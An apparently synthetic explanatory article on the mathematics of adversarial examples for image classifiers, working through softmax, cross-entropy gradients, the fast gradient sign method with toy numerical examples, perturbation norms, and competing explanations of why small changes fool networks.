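# The Mathematics of Adversarial Examples: Input Gradients, Loss Functions, Softmax and Attention

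## Networks, softmax outputs and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual illustration is a photograph of a pig, which an image classifier in lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When 0.005 times a particular noise pattern is added, the classifier labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They constructed such an input for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

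Most methods for finding adversarial examples rely on the derivative of a network's loss with respect to its input. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, can shrink this derivative almost to zero. So can attention, which sets how much each word or image patch contributes to the representation of another. Measuring how well a model withstands adversarial examples therefore requires understanding what the derivative is and when it can be misleading.

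### From input numbers to a loss

A classifier is a function whose input x is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high, for example, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply them by constants called weights, add the results and apply nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights. The course notes *Introduction to adversarial robustness* write the network as a function h with parameters θ that maps an input to k raw scores, called logits, one for each class. A logit can be any real number, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

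Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Take three classes with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials add up to 11.21, which gives the probabilities below.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.659 | 0.417 |
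| Second | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.242 | 1.417 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.099 | 2.317 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, and the ratio of the first two probabilities, 2.718, is the exponential of the difference between their logits.

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is −ln 0.659, or 0.417. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. It also equals the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, minus the correct class's logit, here 2.417 − 2.0 = 0.417.

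Szegedy and colleagues note that a network trained with this loss represents a conditional distribution of the label given the input, which is why people read softmax outputs as probabilities. This reading is reasonable for inputs like the training data, but on other inputs it is a poor guide to how much to trust the answer, as the 99% airliner example shows.

### Moving the weights, then moving the input

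Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of training examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

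A network with one weight w and one input number x is enough to show the procedure. Let the two classes have logits wx and 0, and let the first class be correct. With w = 2 and x = 0.5, the logits are 1 and 0, the correct class has probability 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is −0.134, so one step with a multiplier of 1 raises w to 2.134, which lowers the loss to 0.296.

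Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare training with attacking in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes for an MIT course. Training minimises the loss over the weights, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and maximises the same loss over the input. In the toy network, with w fixed at 2, lowering x from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the loss to 0.371, though the correct class still has the higher probability, 0.690. Lowering x to −0.1 changes the logits to −0.2 and 0, so the second class becomes more probable and the loss rises to 0.798.

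### How large a change counts as small

Without a limit on the change, the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. The definition therefore has to limit the size of the change. The perturbation δ is the list of changes added to the input x, so the model receives x + δ. A norm is a rule that turns this list into a single size, and the budget ε is the largest size the test allows.

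Two norms of the perturbation δ recur, the max norm and the Euclidean norm. The max norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring signs. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) the max norm is 0.04 and the Euclidean norm is 0.05. On a real image the two can differ greatly. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a small photograph by 8/255, eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, gives a max norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms. The first perturbation is smaller in the max norm but larger in the Euclidean norm, so a perturbation budget must specify which norm it uses.

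Neither norm measures whether the picture still looks the same to a person, which is what people care about. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives counterexamples in both directions. A slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but large in norm, because nearly every pixel takes a new value. A change of small norm that removes a few important edges can alter what a person perceives. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of 32 papers, each with more than 100 citations, used norms anyway. A fifth of the 27 assumed a good match with human perception without offering evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification. The same study also cautions against the obvious replacements, including structural similarity (a score that compares local patterns in two images) and distances between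 a network's internal representations. Researchers probably still use norms because they are easy to compute and no alternative is clearly better.

The mismatch distorts scores. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a leading classifier failed on 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After a study with human viewers and GPT-4, the researchers classed 727 of those failures as invalid because the perturbation had spoiled the picture itself. Excluding them would raise the classifier's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human viewers averaged 90.46% on all 10,000 attacked images, assuming they would have got right every image that the classifier did, so even people do not reach a perfect score under that perturbation budget.

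Mądry and colleagues treat the set of allowed changes as a choice specific to each domain. Outside images, as in spam filtering or malware detection, the natural limit is what the attacker loses by making the change. For instance, a spammer can swap only so many words before the message stops making sense.

### The problem, stated formally

With those pieces in place, the attacker's problem fits on one line:

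maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm. For images, every entry of x + δ must also stay in the valid pixel range. This problem is untargeted because any wrong answer will do. In the targeted problem, the attacker picks a class t and minimises loss(θ, x + δ, t) under the same limits, which moves the input towards t. Biggio and Roli call these problems error-generic and error-specific in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field. The two problems coincide when there are only two classes, but with a thousand classes the targeted one is harder, or at least never easier.

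Attacks use the loss as a proxy for their goal of changing the network's answer, but a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give the right answer with a loss of 0.916, while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a wrong answer with a loss of 0.799.

The literature also poses the problem another way. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and looked for the smallest Euclidean change that makes the classifier output a chosen label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss for the chosen label, and searched over the weighting. Fixing the budget instead means finding how badly the model can fail within a stated limit on the change's size. This yields the usual score, robust accuracy, which is the share of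 test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget.

Whichever form one picks, a deep network's loss is neither convex nor concave in δ, and no practical search is guaranteed to find the best δ. A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, but a failed search could mean either that the model is robust there or that the search was too weak.

### What the attacker knows

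The formal problem assumes that the attacker can compute the loss and its derivatives. A white-box attacker can do this because they have the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines white-box more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for anything between white-box and black-box.

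White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker. Vassilev and colleagues justify it as a way of testing a system against the worst case. They also report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. A white-box score is therefore better treated as a measurement of the model than as a prediction of what attackers will do.

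NIST calls the use of adversarial examples evasion. In the 2025 edition, an evasion attack (entry NISTAML.022) changes the inputs to a model that is already trained and deployed, whereas poisoning corrupts the training stage and privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. The edition lists evasion under predictive AI, which mostly means classifiers, and covers chatbots under separate headings such as direct prompting and prompt injection. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December, and still includes evasion among its keywords. It concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and sorts attacks by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026).

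### Two papers from 2013

Evasion is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to find the change to the input.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, came from computer security. Its classifiers, which included support vector machines (an older family of models) and small neural networks, sorted PDF files into legitimate and malicious by thresholding a continuous score. The attack moved a malicious sample down the gradient of that score and projected it back whenever it strayed beyond a set distance from the original. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the most confident mistake within that distance rather than stopping at the decision boundary, because a defender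 could defeat a borderline sample by shifting the threshold a little.

They also noticed that the method can fail when the descent ends in a flat region far from any training data, where the score means little and the sample may still be classified as malicious. To address this, they added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files. Since an attacker cannot easily delete content from a working PDF, realistic changes could only add content.

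Szegedy and colleagues worked on images. For AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, they showed correctly classified photographs that became "ostrich" after changes a viewer could hardly detect. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, roughly 1.7 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. (Their distortion is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so it describes a typical change per pixel.)

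They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. A small change in the right direction can therefore cause more errors than a much larger change in a random direction. Finding that direction requires the gradient, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) soon reduced the search to a single step.

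## Computing the input gradient and taking one step

The one-step method uses the input gradient, the derivatives of the loss with respect to each number in the input, with the weights held fixed. To compute it, we start with the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which has the same short formula in every network that ends in softmax and cross-entropy. We then apply the chain rule backward through the layers to the input.

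### From the loss to the logits

In symbols, with c for the correct class, the cross-entropy loss given earlier is

loss = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)) − z_c

Suppose one logit zⱼ increases slightly. The logarithm changes at the rate exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability pⱼ. The subtracted logit matters only if j is the correct class, and then it contributes −1. Writing the label as a one-hot list y, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, gives

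∂loss/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the result this way. For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 in the earlier table, with the first class correct, the gradient is (−0.341, 0.242, 0.099). The entries always sum to zero. The loss rises when the correct logit falls or any other logit rises, and among the wrong classes, the most probable one has the largest effect. The more general formula in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) implies that the gradient is still "probabilities minus label" when the label spreads its weight over several classes, provided the weights sum to one.

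*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) gives a longer derivation that uses the derivatives of softmax. The derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own logit and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to the logit of another class j. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the correct class's probability, which cancels the same factor in the softmax derivative. Because of this cancellation, the gradient nearly vanishes only for confident right answers, a problem that comes from the choice of loss function. Without it, the gradient would also nearly vanish for confident wrong answers.

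### From the logits to the input

An input number xᵢ affects the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule adds up its effect through each of them:

∂loss/∂xᵢ = (p₁ − y₁)·∂z₁/∂xᵢ + … + (pₖ − yₖ)·∂zₖ/∂xᵢ

The derivatives of the logits with respect to the input numbers form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with one row per class and one column per input number. In matrix notation, the input gradient is g = Jᵀ(p − y). If the network is a single layer of weights, J is the weight matrix, and the input gradient is a weighted sum of its rows.

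In a deep network, J is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers. For a thousand classes and a colour photograph 224 pixels square, it has about 150 million entries. Backpropagation never builds this matrix. It starts from p − y, which has one number per class, and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the last layer, then by that of the layer before, and so on down to the input, so each step produces only a list of numbers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a single backward pass to find the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, and drew the result as a map of the pixels that mattered. Changing the pixel values one at a time and rerunning the network would take 3,072 extra runs even for a colour photograph 32 pixels square.

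A tiny network shows the backward pass at work. It has one input number x and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The first logit is the sum of the two units, the second logit is always 0, and the first class is correct. At x = 0.1 the hidden units are 0.1 and 0, the logits are 0.1 and 0, and the correct class has probability 0.525. The backward pass then runs as follows:

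- The gradient at the logits is (−0.475, 0.475).
- Both hidden units feed the first logit with a weight of 1, so the gradient at their outputs is (−0.475, −0.475).
- The unit ReLU(−x) is off, and a tiny change in x would leave it at zero, so its entry becomes 0.
- The unit ReLU(x) is on and connects to x with a weight of 1, so the input gradient is −0.475.

Lowering x a little therefore raises the loss. We can use the same network to show how far x can fall before this stops being true.

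### An example with four input numbers

This example uses a classifier with four inputs, two classes and no hidden layer. Its weight rows are (2, 0, 1, 0) for class one and (0, 2, 0, 1) for class two, and it has no bias term. The input is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), and its correct class is class one.

The logits are 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7 and 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. Softmax gives class one a probability of 0.599, so the loss is 0.513 and the gradient at the logits is (−0.401, 0.401). Multiplying each weight row by its entry and adding gives the input gradient:

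−0.401 × (2, 0, 1, 0) + 0.401 × (0, 2, 0, 1) = (−0.80, 0.80, −0.40, 0.40)

We now move each input number by 0.1 in the direction of its derivative's sign, so the first and third go down and the second and fourth go up.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) |
| Logits | 1.7 and 1.3 | 1.4 and 1.6 |
| Probability of class one | 0.599 | 0.450 |
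| Loss | 0.513 | 0.798 |
| Predicted class | One | Two |

The class flips because the effects of all four changes add up. The two reductions lower the first logit by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the two increases raise the second by the same amount, so the gap between the logits goes from 0.4 to −0.2.

A step of 0.1 is larger than this input needs. The gap shrinks by six times the step size, so any step above 0.067 is enough. The one-step attacks in *Foolbox*, a software library of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), compute the gradient once, then search along that direction for the smallest step that changes the answer. The result for each input is the distance it had to move, rather than whether the attack succeeded.

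### Why the sign, and when the gradient itself

Both kinds of step start from the same approximation. For a small perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus g·δ, the sum of each derivative times the change in its input. The best first-order step is the δ that maximizes g·δ within the budget, so it depends on the norm that measures the budget.

Under the max norm, each entry of δ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The sum is largest when every entry takes its own best value, which is ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

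δ = ε·sign(g)

and a predicted rise of ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The size of a derivative affects how much its input contributes, but not how far the input should move. An input with a derivative of 0.001 costs nothing extra to move the full distance, so it moves the full distance. (An input with a derivative of exactly zero stays where it is.) Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM.

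Under the Euclidean norm, the entries share one budget, and moving one input further leaves less for the others. Here g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points along the gradient, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is ε times the gradient's length. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists both solutions and adds a third, for a budget on the sum of the absolute changes, which puts the entire change into the one input with the largest derivative. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives FGSM as the limit of a family of norms. In its formula, each entry of the step depends on the size of its derivative raised to a power. The power is 1 for the Euclidean norm and shrinks to 0 for the max norm, so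 the max-norm step depends only on the derivatives' signs.

The signed step can point well away from the gradient, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out. In the four-number example the angle is only 18 degrees, but even this is enough to change which step is better:

| Step from (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) | Max norm | Euclidean norm | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
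|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed step of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.754 | 0.798 |
| Gradient, rescaled to Euclidean norm 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.200 | 0.767 | 0.816 |
| Gradient, rescaled to max norm 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.714 | 0.744 |

Under a Euclidean budget of 0.2, a step along the gradient increases the loss more than the signed step does. However, it moves two of the inputs by 0.126, which exceeds a max-norm budget of 0.1. If the gradient step is scaled down to fit that budget, the other two inputs move only half as far as allowed, and the signed step increases the loss more.

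The same pattern appears in real networks. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, compared seven attacks on image classifiers. Repeated signed steps were the most effective under the max norm, and repeated gradient steps were the most effective under the Euclidean norm. The choice of step also mattered for defence. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.1, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier made errors on 54.0% of test images. Training on images perturbed by signed steps cut this to 24.6%, and training on images perturbed by gradient steps cut it to 13.5%. Readers of a robustness score should therefore check that the attack's steps and the stated budget use the same norm, since a mismatch will make the model look more robust than it is.

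Wong (2022), in *Adversarial*, lecture notes for a University of Pennsylvania course, clips the perturbed image to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The clipped signed step is still the best first-order step within both the perturbation limit and the pixel range, because both apply to each pixel separately. This is not true of the Euclidean step, because all pixels share one limit on the size of the perturbation, and clipping a pixel leaves part of it unused.

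### Why the actual loss exceeds the prediction

In the four-number example, the absolute derivatives sum to 2.408, so a signed step of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.241, from 0.513 to 0.754. The actual loss is 0.798, so the prediction is 0.044 too low. This underestimate is not a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. You and Lee prove this with Hölder's inequality, but the second derivative gives a quicker route. If the logits move in a direction v, the second derivative of the loss along that direction is

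(p₁v₁² + … + pₖvₖ²) − (p₁v₁ + … + pₖvₖ)²

This is the variance of the entries of v, weighted by the softmax probabilities, so it is never negative. The slope of the loss therefore never decreases along the step. When the logits are a linear function of the input, as they are here, the loss is also convex in the input. The first-order prediction follows the tangent, so the actual loss is at least as large as the prediction. Since the predicted rise is never negative, a signed step of any size cannot lower the loss of such a model. Dou, Osher and Wang (2018) prove this for one linear layer followed by softmax in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*.

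The actual loss can exceed the tangent's prediction by at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits, because, as You and Lee show, the second derivative is never more than half the squared length of v. In the example the logits change by −0.3 and 0.3, so the squared length is 0.18 and the limit is 0.045. The loss after the step must therefore lie between 0.754 and 0.799, and it is just below the upper end.

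The gap shrinks faster than the budget. Halving the step to 0.05 gives a predicted loss of 0.633 and an actual loss of 0.644, a gap about a quarter as large. For smooth losses in general, Finlay and colleagues prove that the signed step and the rescaled gradient each come within an error proportional to ε² of the worst loss their budget allows. The proof does not specify the constant in front of ε², which in a strongly curved network could be large enough to make the result useless at practical budgets.

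For a linear model with two classes, no perturbation of the same max norm raises the loss more than the signed step does. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logits, and moving every input in its worst direction shrinks that gap as far as possible. In the example, no perturbation of max norm 0.1 can raise the loss beyond 0.798. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, which is the two-class linear model. With three or more classes, the worst perturbation of a linear model still moves every input up or down by the full ε, because a convex function on a box is largest at a corner, but that corner may not be the one given by the signs of the gradient.

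### Where the guarantee ends

Even in a linear model, the guarantee about the loss does not ensure that the predicted class will change. After the step of 0.05, the loss has risen, but the model still classifies the input correctly, giving class one a probability of 0.525. The abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper states that FGSM "can fool" a broad class of networks, but the theorems establish only that the loss does not fall.

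Convexity hinders targeted attacks, which step down the gradient of the loss for the target class. The loss falls by less than the tangent predicts and may not fall at all. Suppose a model has one input number x and three classes with logits 0, x and −x, and the target is the class whose logit is fixed at 0. At x = 0.1 the loss for the target is 1.102 and the gradient is positive, so the attack decreases x. A step of 0.5 takes x past the minimum at zero to −0.4, and the loss rises to 1.151. Dou and colleagues can guarantee a targeted step only below a certain size, which their formula gives as 0.095 for this model.

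Hidden layers remove the guarantee for untargeted attacks as well, because a ReLU network is linear only as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. The network with hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) has a loss of 0.644 at x = 0.1, and its input gradient there is negative, so FGSM lowers x. With ε = 0.5, the step goes to x = −0.4. The first unit switches off, the second switches on, and the first logit rises to 0.4. The loss falls to 0.513, so the attack has made the network more confident in the right answer. The highest loss within the allowed range is 0.693, at x = 0, which the step passed over. FGSM always moves by a fixed amount and so does not explore the rest of the allowed region, a weakness that You and Lee describe in general terms.

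For a network with one hidden layer, Dou and colleagues give a budget below which no unit can switch. This budget is the smallest absolute value entering any hidden unit, divided by the largest sum of absolute weights feeding a single unit. It is 0.1 in the toy network. In a real network with thousands of units, the value entering some unit is almost always very close to zero, so the guaranteed budget is probably tiny.

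Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how far real budgets exceed this limit. They developed a method that divides the straight line between two inputs into the exact segments on which a ReLU network is linear, and applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. The lines had many segments, where the guarantee would require only one, and usually had more than lines of the same length in a random direction. They then compared the gradient at the original image, the only one FGSM uses, with the gradients in the later segments. The relative error, averaged over all the images, was above 250%.

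Convexity therefore cannot explain why FGSM works on deep networks at ordinary budgets. But the measurements do not show that FGSM should fail, because the loss keeps rising as long as the gradient has a positive dot product with the step, even if the gradient changes a great deal. FGSM's success on deep networks is an experimental finding, so it has to be tested on each network.

### The experiments of 2014

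Goodfellow and colleagues ran the first such tests. In their best-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the sign of the input gradient, a pattern that looks like coloured noise. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern itself "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. Adding 0.007 times the pattern to the photograph changed the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In GoogLeNet's pixel scaling, 0.007 is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store.

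They also ran FGSM on whole test sets, including that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of the models they tested was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Test images | Budget (max norm) | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
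| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, and the changes are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to images preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with a budget on pixels between 0 and 1.

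The model without hidden layers had the highest error rate, which fits the convexity argument. In an even simpler test, logistic regression was used to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% at a perturbation budget of 0.25. In a two-class linear model, the signs of the gradient depend only on the weights and the class, so one pattern worked for every three and its negative for every seven. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur meant their measurements to refute this explanation.

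FGSM needs only one gradient, so it also made training on adversarial examples practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after an FGSM step. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. As a control, they trained a network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. This noise had the same max norm as the FGSM perturbations, but the network's error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2%.

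The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the same one-step attack used in training. Later work found that networks trained this way often fail against attacks that take several smaller steps. In catastrophic overfitting, the extreme case that You and Lee describe, resistance to multi-step attacks collapses during training while the network still withstands the one-step attack. An FGSM score on its own is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

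Single-step attacks are still used in training because they take less computation. In You and Lee's experiments on CIFAR-10, training a large network with ten-step attacks took 24.2 hours and gave a robust accuracy of 49.8% under a suite of stronger attacks. A modern one-step method that adds random noise before the step took 3.4 hours and reached 46.6%. Replacing its training loss with the upper bound described above, the tangent plus a quarter of the squared change in the logits, raised its robust accuracy to 49.9% and its training time to 5.0 hours. But a variant that phases the bound out during training lowered another one-step method's robust accuracy from 45.2% to 36.8%.

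## Why a small change to every input number is enough

In the four-number example, each input had to move by more than 0.067 before the classifier's answer changed. With thousands of inputs, each one can move much less, because their effects add up.

### Adding up the changes

A linear score multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Its derivatives are the weights, so with d inputs a signed step of size ε raises it by

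ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose the weight vector has a Euclidean length of one and all its entries have the same absolute value. Each weight is then 1/√d or −1/√d, and the score changes by ε√d. The table gives the results for ε = 8/255 on colour photographs 32 and 224 pixels square.

| | 3,072 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Effect of moving one input by 8/255 | 0.00057 | 0.000081 |
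| Total effect when every sign matches | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Typical total effect with random signs | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Each input in the larger photograph has a seventh of the effect, but there are 49 times as many inputs, so the total is seven times as large. If the inputs move up or down at random, most of their effects cancel, and the typical total is ε however many inputs there are. Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why training on random noise gave so little protection. Such noise often has almost no effect on the loss, and in many cases lowers it.

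For a given total length, weights of equal size produce the largest change. Gaussian weights (drawn from a bell curve) with the same total length would give changes of about 1.39 and 9.7 for the two photographs. If only one weight were nonzero, with the same total length, the change would be 0.03 for both. The number of inputs therefore matters only if the score depends on many of them.

### The linear explanation

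Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. An ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size. But if the weights have an average size of m, a signed step changes a linear score by εmd. With m fixed, this change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside an image), because a linear model responds to patterns that line up with its weights even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

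Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small changes to every input number to add up. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear functions are easier to train, and they tune older sigmoid networks so that the units stay mostly in their nearly linear range.

Szegedy and colleagues had earlier offered a different explanation, that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the input space, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the signed-gradient direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against the step size. Each logit followed a few straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against such pockets, at least along that line.

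*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also found that different models often make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier without hidden layers both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This could be because both models resemble the same linear classifier, or because they learned the same features for another reason.

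A third test used a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades with distance from a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. So a strongly nonlinear model can at least avoid confident mistakes, but Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deep versions of such models to fit the training data well.

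### Boundary tilting and other objections

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the change in the score should be judged relative to the score itself. They argued that if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, both the change and the score grow in proportion to d, so their ratio stays constant. They tested this by training linear support vector machines to distinguish threes from sevens, using 28×28-pixel images and the same images enlarged to 200×200. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 51 times as many inputs did not make the classifier noticeably more vulnerable.

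They also constructed a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity and many inputs are not enough to produce them. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey at the decision boundary and then white, so the image then really belongs to the other class.

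Tanay and Griffin considered the adversarial examples of linear classifiers, where they exist, a different phenomenon from those of deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on threes and sevens are plainly visible and resemble the average three minus the average seven, while those that fool GoogLeNet are nearly invisible and look like noise.

Their alternative starts from the observation that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still run very close to the images if it tilts in a direction in which the images hardly vary. Consider an example with two input numbers, where x₁ is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and x₂ never exceeds 0.001 in size. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is always right, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from the point (1, 0). A classifier that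 uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ is also always right, because 10x₂ never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its boundary passes through (0.990, −0.099), which is only 0.0995 from (1, 0).

Tanay and Griffin calculated a similar case for normally distributed data. When the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications, so accuracy hardly constrains the tilt. In their experiments, the strongest adversarial examples appeared when training used too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data). *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

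Boundary tilting is compatible with a linear score, since the tilted classifier above is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute a linear score's fragility to the number of inputs, while Tanay and Griffin attribute it to large weights in directions in which the data barely vary.

The argument about ratios holds only if the weights match the image, as an enlarged pattern of weights matches an enlarged three, so that the score grows in proportion to d. If the weights have random signs unrelated to the image, the terms of the score mostly cancel. With pixel values of about 0.5 and the weight sizes in the table, the score would then typically be about 0.5 for both photographs, while the signed step would move it by 1.74 or 12.2. Trained networks could resemble either case, so experiments are needed to tell which.

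Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear segments between images and their adversarial versions, so the linear explanation cannot be literally true. A weaker version, which only requires the slope along the step to stay large enough, could still be true.

### Gradient size and the number of inputs

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' growth rate and extended the argument to deep networks. If the derivatives of the loss with respect to the d input numbers have average size s, a signed step of size ε in every input number raises the loss by about εds. For this rise to stay bounded as d grows, s must shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

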